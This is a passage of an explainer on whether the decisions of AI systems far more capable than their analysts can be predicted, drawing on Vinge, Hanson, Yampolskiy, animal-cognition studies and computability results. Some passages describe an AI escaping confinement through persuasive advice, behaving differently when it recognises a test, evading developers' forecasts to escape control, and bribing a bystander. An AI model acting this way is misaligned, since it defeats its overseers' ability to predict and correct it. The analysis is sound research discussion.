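# Predicting the decisions of systems far more capable than their analysts

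## What the dispute is about

People who study advanced AI disagree about whether anyone can usefully predict what a system far more capable than humans will do. Some think specific models of such a system are worthless because it will make decisions its analysts cannot imagine, much as a cat cannot foresee its owner's plans. Others think parts of its behaviour are predictable and that forecasters should work as hard as they can on those parts.

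In this debate, a *more capable system* is an agent or group of agents that reaches its goals in a given domain better than its analyst would. The *analyst* is the person, team or weaker program that makes the prediction. A chess program can be more capable than its programmers at chess and useless at everything else.

### The argument in steps

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. A far more capable system has options that its analysts cannot think of.
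2. A model of the system contains only options that its makers thought of.
3. So the model will miss the decisions that matter.

The argument for step 1 is that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence, and no human analyst is one. *Event horizon thesis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, gives roughly this argument and adds that some predictions are still possible. The argument rules out only an analyst who is right every time. Vinge's principle, a more careful version, concerns exact actions within one domain. Comparisons with animals also bear mainly on step 1, since they are meant to show how completely a weaker mind can fail to see the options a stronger one has.

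Step 2 of the argument fails for any model that does not list options, including economic models and trend models. For example, an economist can predict that airlines will burn less fuel when its price rises without knowing whether they will fly slower or buy new aircraft.

Other critics grant the first two steps but deny that step 3 follows. Their usual example is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. A player who cannot predict any of Stockfish's moves can still predict with great confidence who will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, generalises from this case. It argues that as a system gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that the system will reach the outcome it is steering toward. Tests on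 chess engines and language models bear mostly on step 3.

In a recent exchange in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a related argument. She said in a video that nobody can name the operations by which machines would build machines smarter than people, so the expectation that they soon will has no rational basis. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replied that this reasoning is not specific to AI. It would also rule out economists' growth forecasts, which rest on technology that does not exist yet, and the August 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. The reply is effective against the inference from "we lack the details" to "we know nothing", but less so against the three-step argument. That argument also relies on the difficulty of foreseeing the choices of something cleverer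 than oneself, which the physicists of 1939 were not trying to do.

Others accept most of the argument and dispute none of its steps. They object, for practical reasons, only to the advice usually drawn from it, that forecasters should stop.

### Vinge's wall, and the milder claim

The best-known source of the argument is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In *Technological Singularity*, a revision for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) changed "our models" to "our old models", which leaves more room for new models to replace the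 ones that fail.

The image of a wall comes from the same essay, in which Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who write specific stories about what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and he chose the rise of humankind. The novelists' difficulty is fairly weak evidence for a general limit on knowledge, though, because a novelist needs particular characters doing particular things, which is about the most demanding kind of prediction.

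Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson sought proper criticism of the idea. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list in September 1998. This group mostly disputed the claim of unknowability, whereas Vinge's earlier audiences had mostly doubted that human-level AI was possible.

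In his replies, Vinge started from two propositions: that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said this mild form of the claim was still very credible. He also said he chose the word "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that prediction is impossible beyond it.

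Hanson objected mainly to step 1. He argued that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and would draw on an extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for people who might otherwise think seriously about the future. He said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that doing so was a matter of life and death if the transition came gradually.

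The *strong unknowability claim* is that nothing worthwhile can be known in advance about what a far more capable system will do. The *mild unknowability claim* is that the results of superhuman intelligence will be harder to understand in advance than past progress was. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky describes a school of thought, which he attributes to Vinge, that states the strong claim bluntly. It argues that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you must play at its level, and therefore the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable".

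A single worthwhile prediction that comes true would refute the strong claim. The mild claim is a comparison, so it could still be true after many such successes. To test it, someone would have to measure how much forecasts get worse, if at all, as the gap in capability widens.

### Five things one might predict

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different predictions in mind. For example, a patient about to have an appendix removed knows far less about surgery than the surgeon, but can still try to predict five different things.

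| Target | The patient's prediction | A parallel for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The surgeon will put the third stitch here | The system will send this message next |
| Kind of action | The surgeon will cut, and will wait for the anaesthetic first | The system will try to get more computing power |
| Outcome | The appendix will be out by evening | The system will win the contract it is bidding for |
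| Total effect | About ten of the surgeon's next 200 patients will get an infection | AI will raise economic growth by some percentage |
| Date | The operation will take place on Thursday | AI will automate AI research in a given year |

The patient is very bad at predicting the surgeon's exact actions because the surgeon is so much more skilled. The same gap in skill makes the outcome easier to predict, since a better surgeon is more likely to succeed in removing the appendix. But that prediction depends on knowing what the surgeon is trying to do, and a patient who misjudged the surgeon's intentions would be just as confident and wrong. Stockfish is a clear example partly because everyone knows it is playing to win, whereas nobody has that assurance about the goals of a future AI system.

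*Total effect* means the combined result of a great many actions, including side effects. The patient cannot predict who will get an infection but can look up the hospital's infection rate. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in relatively simple chaotic systems in physics, one can often predict the statistics of the motion but not the particular path. The comparison is limited because a strategic agent, unlike a chaotic system, might change its statistics on purpose.

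The date of the operation depends on the waiting list and on who else falls ill, so the surgeon may guess it no better than the patient. A failed forecast of when a more capable system will arrive is therefore poor evidence about whether anyone can predict what it will do.

Vinge's 1993 essay contains several of these kinds of prediction. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also argued that confinement would fail. If your captors thought a million times more slowly than you do, he reasoned, within some years of your time you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This is an *outcome prediction* that also names a kind of action, but it doesn't specify the advice. The only target he didn't try to predict was the exact action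 a superhuman mind would take next.

### Mechanical and economic models

A *mechanical model* computes a result from fixed quantitative relations, without representing anyone's choices. The standard example in AI is the trend in *time horizons*, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined the horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time, and found it doubling about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

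*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Five hours, doubling every seven months, grows to about 16 hours in a year. The pace has since picked up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With that figure, the same formula, which uses no information about what any system or company wants, gives about 50 hours.

Feedback models are mechanical too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the possible acceleration of AI research as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The forecast then depends on how strongly each stage drives the next.

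An *economic model* derives behaviour from goals, constraints, prices and competition. Vinge's essay uses an informal one. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a military, commercial or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Because rivals all want that advantage, Vinge could predict that someone would build the technology without knowing who or how. His actors are ordinary people and governments, so it remains an open question whether the same reasoning holds for actors far more capable than the economist.

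An economic model fails when it has the wrong goals or constraints, while a mechanical model fails when the relation it extrapolates stops holding, which a more capable system might cause. Yudkowsky made the related point in the MIRI essay that extrapolating Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the strong unknowability claim. Yet people often assert both. Vinge based his date largely on a hardware trend, but he used it to predict when the wall would arrive, not what lay behind it.

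### When a prediction is useful

A prediction can be true and still be useless. For example, "The system will do something surprising" will probably turn out to be true, but it helps nobody. A *useful prediction* beats a stated simple baseline and could change someone's decision. The baseline is a forecast that takes almost no thought, such as that next year will resemble this one or that the trend will continue.

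Probability forecasts have two standard checks. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the things a forecaster calls 80% likely should occur. The *Brier score* also rewards confident forecasts that turn out right. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

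A real forecast shows how this works. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that recent progress looked as if it might be faster than that, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a figure below about 15 and a one-in-five chance of one above about 40. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks than the one Cotra had in mind. Taking 27 as the answer anyway gives these scores:

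| Statement | Cotra's probability | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15 hours | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Above 24 hours | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Above 40 hours | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

Cotra's average score is 0.11. A simple trend line that put the horizon just under 20 hours, with complete certainty, would get the middle statement wrong and score 0.33. That comparison is too favorable to Cotra, because no sensible forecaster would be so sure of a trend. A less certain version of the trend forecast, with probabilities of 90%, 30% and 10%, would score 0.17, so her adjustment still improved the score, but by less. All three statements concern one number, so they provide almost no evidence about her calibration. Measuring that would require dozens of separate events.

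The measurement can be less certain than the forecast. In March, when a new model was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra already thought her January forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both her whole forecast range and the baseline.

Stockfish beats every human chess player, including its own programmers, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. In these domains, analysts can already check their predictions against the behavior of a system more capable than they are.

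## What cats, insects and goldfish can predict about people

A cat that has lived with a family for years can predict quite a lot about them. It waits by its bowl shortly before dinner and hides when the vacuum cleaner comes out. But it cannot foresee that its owner will have it neutered or that the family will move to another city, because the reasons for those decisions (overcrowded animal shelters, a job offer, a mortgage) involve concepts that cats do not have.

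Sceptics about prediction think people would be in much the same position with a far more capable AI system. This comparison is more worrying than the idea that a better mind thinks of more options. Watching the owner for longer would not have helped the cat, since ten years of dinners contain no information about mortgages. The cat also had no warning that its predictions were about to fail, because they had worked well until that morning. The decisions it missed probably affected its life more than any others. Forecasters could likewise have a long record of correct predictions about AI systems and still miss the few decisions that matter most.

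### Dogs, goldfish and chimpanzees

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He meant that a faster mind is not necessarily a better one. To show what he meant by a better one, he liked to contrast Mark Twain with a goldfish. If you brought Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish. Vinge still held this view in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said that he was more inclined than most people to think nobody could see past the singularity, and that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he and his interviewer were having.

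The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of animal. In *Re: The Singularity*, a post to an email list for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Kessell-Haak (1998) suggested that chimpanzees were a better comparison. Caged chimpanzees can partly predict what people will do inside the cage, he wrote, but cannot begin to understand the deeper concepts that drive their keepers. This is very close to the cat comparison, in that the weaker mind can still predict something. Two months later, in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, Hanson (1998) forwarded a message in which Vinge expected a change about as large as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". A chimpanzee can learn its keeper's routine, but a goldfish might learn only that food comes from above. Nobody knows how to measure which of them people would resemble, so the comparison cannot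 settle how much people could predict.

### Insects that get by

Some people on the list made much stronger claims. In another post titled *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) quoted a participant, Dan C., who thought it impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson replied that Dan C. probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Dan C. answered that for a black hole he could look up the method or ask an expert. His answer is fair, since nobody is yet an expert on superintelligence, but it shows only that no method exists yet.

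In *Are posthumans understandable?*, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) questioned the common analogy that a posthuman (a being far beyond present humans) will be to people as people are to insects. Insects understand nothing about people, so the analogy seems to imply that people could understand nothing about posthumans. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything at all, so their failure to understand people in particular proves little. An insect's instincts do contain a rough model of the world, including flowers, predators and hunger, and he suggested that a fairer test is whether this model works about as well for people as it does for everything else.

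Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans, often harming us. None of these insects can predict most of what people do, but they can predict some of what affects them. Finney thought people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

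The weakness of this argument is how insects got their model. Natural selection fitted butterflies to large predators over millions of years by killing the ones that reacted badly. A child with a net moves enough like an older kind of predator for the same reaction to work. Insects do much worse with things people have only recently started doing. Moths circle porch lights, and no instinct warns a beetle that someone is about to pave its meadow, which is at least as great a threat as the net. As Vinge noted in his essay, animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run "what-if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. So an insect's model of people works for behaviour that stays the same over many generations. An AI system that changes every few months would give its analysts far less time, although people don't have to rely on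 natural selection to learn.

In his reply to Finney (1998), Hanson wrote that people usually kill ants when they can because they have no way to ask ants for anything. If you could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area, you would love ants. Most software is much dumber than an ant, yet people use it because they can tell it what to do. Hanson thought human language was flexible enough that a far more capable being could always tell people what it wanted done. He was writing about whether people would be useful, but his argument also bears on prediction, because a worker who receives instructions learns something about the employer's plans if the employer is honest.

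### Can people understand anything that is explained to them?

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison mainly because it treats intelligence as a ladder on which nobody can understand anyone much higher up. In the 1998 discussion, he argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have general language and can reason about almost any subject, including minds unlike their own. He treated this ability as a threshold that a mind either has or has not crossed, so the gap between a goldfish and a person is a poor guide to the gap between a person and something smarter. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, went further, writing that with enough people and enough time "we can compute and understand just about anything important".

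Some mathematics supports this optimism. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a very simple machine can carry out any step-by-step computation if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is such a machine, and could in principle work through every step that an AI system takes.

In practice, reproducing an AI's calculations by hand would take too long. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second. At one operation per second, a person would need about 30 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. A billion people sharing the work would need about eleven days, if they never slept or made a mistake, and possibly none of them would understand what the calculation was for. A prediction is useful only if it arrives before the event, so the argument from the Church–Turing thesis supports Hanson only if people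 can find shortcuts. Often they can, as when a physicist calculates the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, but the thesis does not guarantee that one exists.

Hanson's reply also concerns understanding more than prediction, and Vinge's own example shows the difference. Mark Twain could have understood a smartphone once somebody explained it to him, but that does not mean he could have predicted one in 1880. People might likewise be able to follow a far more capable system's reasons afterwards without being able to guess them beforehand. The goldfish comparison would then be wrong, but most of the practical difficulty of predicting the system would remain.

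Vinge could offer only his intuition against the argument about abstract thought, and he apologised that several of his reasons for it depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, mostly drawn from computing systems spread over many machines. In his later message about the chimpanzee and the goldfish, he wrote that if engineers could scale up such systems until some of the parts were as capable as a human, strange things would happen to the notion of a persistent self. An analyst predicting what an agent will do normally starts by asking what it wants, which becomes hard when the agent keeps merging with others and splitting apart. This is one of the few specific suggestions in the exchange about which human concept might fail. But Vinge explained it in a few sentences that ordinary readers can follow, so it is not a very convincing example of something beyond human understanding.

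By September, Hanson had accepted Vinge's phrase "qualitatively less understandable", and he wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) that the central issue was now timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would agree that the world might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

One disagreement about prediction remained. In *Incomprehensible Minds* Hanson had described human foresight as fading into "a fog of possibilities". On this view, people foresee less the further ahead they look, but more effort helps. In the alternative he described, people can list many possible minds, but the important ones will depend on concepts humans can't grasp. More effort would then produce better descriptions of minds that turn out not to matter.

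### What cats infer about people

Both the cat comparison and Finney's reply depend on what animals can predict, and biologists have tested this in cats. *Vocal recognition of owners by domestic cats* (Saito and Shinozuka, 2013) tested whether 20 cats knew their owners' voices. With its owner out of sight, each cat heard recordings of three strangers calling its name, then one of its owner calling it. Animals usually respond less as a sound becomes familiar, so a renewed response suggests that they have noticed a difference. Fifteen cats responded less to the third stranger than to the first, and those fifteen responded more strongly again to their owner. The responses were mostly ear and head movements.

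The biologist Jerry Coyne pointed out in *Stunning new research* (2013), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, that the results were only just significant, with *p*-values of 0.03 to 0.05, and that the cats may have noticed how the owner pronounced the name rather than the voice itself. The owner's recording also came fourth every time, and another stranger's voice played after it drew a similar response. So this is fairly weak evidence that cats recognise their owners, and recognising someone is only a first step toward predicting what they will do.

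Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, came closer to testing a prediction. They left each of 50 cats alone in a familiar room and played the owner's voice five times from a speaker outside the door. 2.5 seconds later, they played either the owner's voice or a stranger's, from either the same speaker or one at least four metres away inside the room. Eight people watched the videos without knowing which sound the cat had heard, and rated its surprise from 0 to 4. Cats seemed most surprised when the owner's voice came from the new place, as if the owner had teleported, and less surprised when a stranger's voice came from there (*p* = 0.021).

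The result suggests that cats keep track of where an unseen owner is and expect the next call to come from there. But the analysis appears to have counted each rater's score separately, giving about 650 scores from only 82 video clips, so the difference is probably less certain than the *p*-value implies. In a further experiment with electronic sounds, cats reacted to any sound from the new place, whether or not it matched the earlier one, which fits the idea that the owner's voice is special. In another, which used the meows of cats they lived with, the researchers did not find the teleportation effect they expected. No condition gave the owner enough time to walk to the second speaker, so it is unclear whether cats have any idea of how fast an owner can move.

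Other researchers have tested whether cats use human gestures to find food. A person looks or points at one of two containers and the cat chooses one, so guessing would succeed half the time. Pongrácz, Szapu and Faragó (2019), in *Cats (Felis silvestris catus) read human gaze for referential information*, tested 41 cats at home. The cats followed the person's gaze to the right container 70% of the time. Mäses and Wascher (2023), in *Assessing cats' (Felis catus) sensitivity to human pointing gestures*, found that nine rescue cats chose correctly 74.4% of the time when a person pointed.

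The cats that completed the gaze study were probably better than average. Salamon, Uccheddu and colleagues (2023), in *Dogs outperform cats both in their testability and relying on human pointing gestures*, note that 58 of the original 99 cats dropped out. If the dropouts would have chosen at random, the success rate for all 99 would have been about 58%. In Salamon and colleagues' own laboratory, only 15 of 43 cats made a choice often enough for the researchers to score their success, compared with all 21 dogs, and the dogs were more successful. Many cats are nervous in unfamiliar rooms, so their reluctance to choose does not necessarily mean they failed to understand people.

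A 70% success rate still counts as useful prediction in the sense defined earlier, because it beats a simple baseline and changes which container the cat chooses. A forecaster who said 70% every time and was right 70% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. This small improvement is enough to show that the strong unknowability claim is false for cats and people.

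Dogs may also be able to tell what a person intends. *Unwilling or unable* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) compared dogs' reactions to a person who teased them with food and to one who seemed willing to hand it over but could not. The dogs reacted differently, in the direction the researchers had predicted. Recognizing intent is closer to predicting a kind of action, since an unwilling person and an unable one will probably do different things next.

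The following table sorts these results by the five targets, and adds what the cat would have needed to know about the house move.

| Target | What pets seem able to predict | What the cat needed to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The owner's next call will come from behind the door | The owner will sign a lease this afternoon |
| Kind of action | This person is not going to hand over the food | The owner will pack up the house |
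| Outcome | Looking in this container will lead to food | The family will live somewhere else |
| Total effect | Not tested in these studies | The cat will lose its whole territory |
| Date | Not tested, though many pets anticipate mealtimes | The move will happen on Saturday |

In the middle column, the pets predict events a few seconds or at most a few hours ahead, almost all involving food or company. The predictions in the right-hand column concern events days or weeks ahead that depend on human institutions. None of the experiments tested predictions of that kind, so we can learn little from them about whether a cat's foresight fades gradually or stops suddenly.

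The people in the gaze and pointing experiments were also trying to help. If an experimenter looked at the empty container instead, a cat that follows gaze 70% of the time would find the food only 30% of the time. Salamon and colleagues mention earlier tests in which dogs made mistakes because they were sensitive to human signals. An animal that predicts people by trusting their signals does well only while those people are honest, and an analyst who relies on an AI system's explanations has the same problem.

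### What people can do that cats cannot

A cat that could keep records might notice that nearly every cat on its street had gone into a carrier at about six months old and come back neutered. It could then predict the kind of action, the outcome and the approximate date without knowing why people do this. An analyst can likewise foresee a decision without knowing the reasons for it when similar decisions have happened before, although the original comparison assumes otherwise. Records would not have helped the first cats that anyone neutered. A slow transition would let people collect many cases while the stakes were still low, but a fast one might not.

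People also pool what they know. On the same list as Finney, Damien Sullivan wrote in September 1998 that, by some accounts, no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, though companies build both. So a thousand analysts with libraries and computers can understand more than any one person can. But AI systems can also pool knowledge, probably faster, so this advantage over cats may not narrow the gap between people and AI.

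The largest difference is that people build and train the systems they want to predict. Cats did not choose their owners' upbringing and cannot experiment on them. Developers can copy an AI system, put it in an invented situation and see what it does, and they can repeat the test a thousand times. They can also ask the system for its reasons, and chess players have already learned some new ideas from a program that beats them all. A cat with even part of this access, such as the ability to test how its owner would respond to a job offer, would have had a reasonable chance of predicting the move. These methods are not foolproof, however. Training a system does not reveal exactly what goals it has acquired, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise an invented situation and behave differently in a real one.

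Some decisions might still depend on a concept that no analyst has. A surgeon from 1700 visiting a modern operating theatre would recognise the scalpel and could guess that someone was about to cut the patient open. He would not guess that everyone would first spend several minutes scrubbing their hands, because he has never heard of germs. After watching ten operations, he could predict the scrubbing without knowing what it was for. Before the first one, however, he could not have known that his forecast would be wrong about hand-scrubbing rather than about the lighting or the number of people in the room.

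An analyst who lacks a concept that an AI uses likewise cannot list the decisions that will depend on it. The analyst can still reserve some probability for unlisted events, based on how often such events have made earlier forecasts wrong. This works if they keep occurring at about the same rate. If the gap in capability grows, the past rate will probably be too low, and the animal comparisons don't show how much to raise it.

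## What can be proved about predicting a more capable agent

Comparisons with animals can show that a weaker mind sometimes fails to predict a stronger one, while a proof might show that it must always fail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has offered such a proof. Other researchers have proved narrower results, some of which help forecasters.

### Yampolskiy's proof

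In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof formalises the argument for the sceptics' first step.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
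4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof depends on what "accurately" means in line 1. Suppose an AI system makes 40 decisions while running a company for a month, and an analyst has a 90% chance of predicting each one. On average she gets 36 right, but she gets all 40 right only about 1.5% of the time. If she ran the company by her own predictions, she would usually differ from the system on about four decisions, and those might be the ones that made the company money. She is therefore less capable than the system, even though her predictions are very good. The proof reaches a contradiction only if she predicts every decision exactly, which few forecasters would claim to do.

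An analyst can also recognise a good decision that she could not have found. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, an analyst shown three candidate plans might correctly pick the one that a far more capable system would choose, even if she could not have invented any of them. However, someone would have to supply the candidates, and that could be the hard part.

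Line 3 also fails for an analyst with inside information. A secretary who has read the chief executive's diary can predict the executive's whole day but could not run the company in her place. Similarly, someone who reads an AI system's plans before it acts on them can predict its actions without being as capable as the system.

Yampolskiy allows for much of this, stating that the result does not exclude better-than-random statistical predictions and only limits how good they can be. He also suggests a rule of thumb that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This rule would support the mild unknowability claim, but the paper offers no measurements to back it. The paper ends with its own confident prediction about kinds of action, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue the same intermediate goals.

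Safety does not require people to predict every decision. An engineer can design a train's automatic brake, for example, without knowing when a driver will speed. Unpredictability therefore does not establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible forever.

### Vinge's principle and its conditions

Vinge's principle, a more careful version of the same idea, holds that an analyst who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do in a domain would be at least as capable as the agent in that domain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play and to analysts who work without a machine's help.

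Both conditions matter. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play better than they do, and its moves rarely surprise them. Anyone with a second copy of a chess program can often find its next move by running the copy. A reader commenting under the entry suggests adding a time limit, to exclude an analyst who could work out the moves by hand given unlimited time.

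The principle still allows predictions about outcomes, as in the Stockfish example. *Vingean uncertainty* is Arbital's term for being unsure of an agent's next action but confident that it will reach its goal.

You can be unable to predict the steps someone will take and still be almost certain of the result. Suppose you watch a jeweller open her own safe, which has a three-digit code that you do not know. For each digit, the best you can do is give every number a 10% chance, yet you are almost certain that the safe will open. If a machine instead picked each digit at random, using the same probabilities as your forecast, your forecast for each digit would not change, but the machine would open the safe only one time in a thousand.

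Arbital makes this point by comparing the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from the opponent's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably seen something good. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The jeweller knows a fact that you don't, while Deep Blue does a calculation that its opponent has no time to do, but the effect on the forecast is similar.

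A forecaster who simulated a capable AI system by repeatedly drawing from its most plausible next actions would be simulating RandomBlue, and would badly underestimate what the real system could achieve. It would be better to start from the system's goal and its record of success.

The sceptics' first step is that a far more capable system has options its analysts cannot think of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it will not knock the board over. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people, because it might search among options that people find hard to think about and still do worse overall.

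A strongly uncontainable agent knows facts that people do not, and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise as good. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but a drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, because they lack the physics needed to see why it would work. An analyst in the same position could not pick the best plan from a list, but could still predict some outcomes. If the air conditioner's inventor had a good record and said the machine was for cooling, the householder could reasonably expect a cooler house.

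Yudkowsky qualifies even the exception for simple games, because the computer playing the game is part of a complicated world. In his example, a program that plays noughts and crosses can do no better than draw against a competent human, unless it finds a way to turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

Nobody has proved that future AI systems will be strongly uncontainable. One argument for expecting this, which Yampolskiy quotes, is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the strategies of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. The opposing argument is that people now understand some domains very well. For example, chemists know enough about chemical reactions to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

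### Why no shortcut works for every program

None of these arguments uses a precise measure of intelligence, but computer scientists have exact results about prediction that use running time instead. The main one is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, computers with enough extra time can solve problems they could not solve before. For example, a program can answer some types of yes-or-no question in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the question, even though no program can always answer them in about *n*² steps.

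The idea behind the proof shows why this matters for prediction. Suppose someone writes a program called Oracle. Given any program that runs for up to a million steps and then answers yes or no, Oracle predicts the answer in only half a million steps. A mischievous programmer then writes Contrary, which runs Oracle on Contrary's own code and gives the opposite answer. If Oracle predicts yes, Contrary answers no, and the other way round. Contrary finishes well within its million steps, so it is one of the programs that Oracle should get right, and Oracle gets it wrong. Hence no program can predict every other program much faster than by running it. (The full theorem also accounts for the extra steps that a computer needs to run one program inside another.)

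This worst-case result guarantees that some program will defeat any fast predictor, but it does not show that most programs will, or that any particular one will. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, takes about a billion steps, but someone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can predict its answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in under a minute. Nobody has shown whether the decisions of a highly capable AI system are more like this sum or more like Contrary. Probably only some of them have shortcuts.

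Contrary also needs Oracle's code. If forecasters published an exact method for predicting an AI system, the system could likewise run the method and then do something else, provided it had enough computing power. It would do so only if it gained something by proving the forecasters wrong. A system that wants cheap electricity has no reason to buy expensive electricity to make a forecast wrong, but a system trying to escape its developers' controls might have a very good reason to avoid doing what they expect.

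Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a particular way, such as producing a certain output. The theorem covers even programs far simpler than the people who write them, so it has little to do with the gap in capability between a system and its analysts. Engineers can still prove that particular programs, including some that control aircraft, will never make certain errors.

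The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out its details faster than by running it. Yampolskiy quotes a finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld that such processes can still be predictable on a larger scale. They built simplified models that left out the small details but reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals. A forecaster may similarly be able to predict AI's total effect on the economy without predicting any individual decision.

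### What past behaviour reveals

Analysts usually try to predict a system from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), from Google DeepMind, works out how much this method can predict. It considers an analyst who has watched an AI system in one environment and wants to know what it will decide in another. The analyst sees the system's decisions, the circumstances in which it made them, and how well each one turned out.

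The paper makes two main assumptions about the system. The first is that it has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever the model implies will give the best result on average. The second, which the paper calls *grounding*, is that the model is correct about the effects of each decision in the original environment. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for a competent system that has had plenty of practice. But the analyst cannot look inside the model, and many different models would fit everything the analyst has seen.

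The paper's running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Each patient has either higher or lower blood pressure. Out of every 100 patients who receive each treatment, the analyst sees these results:

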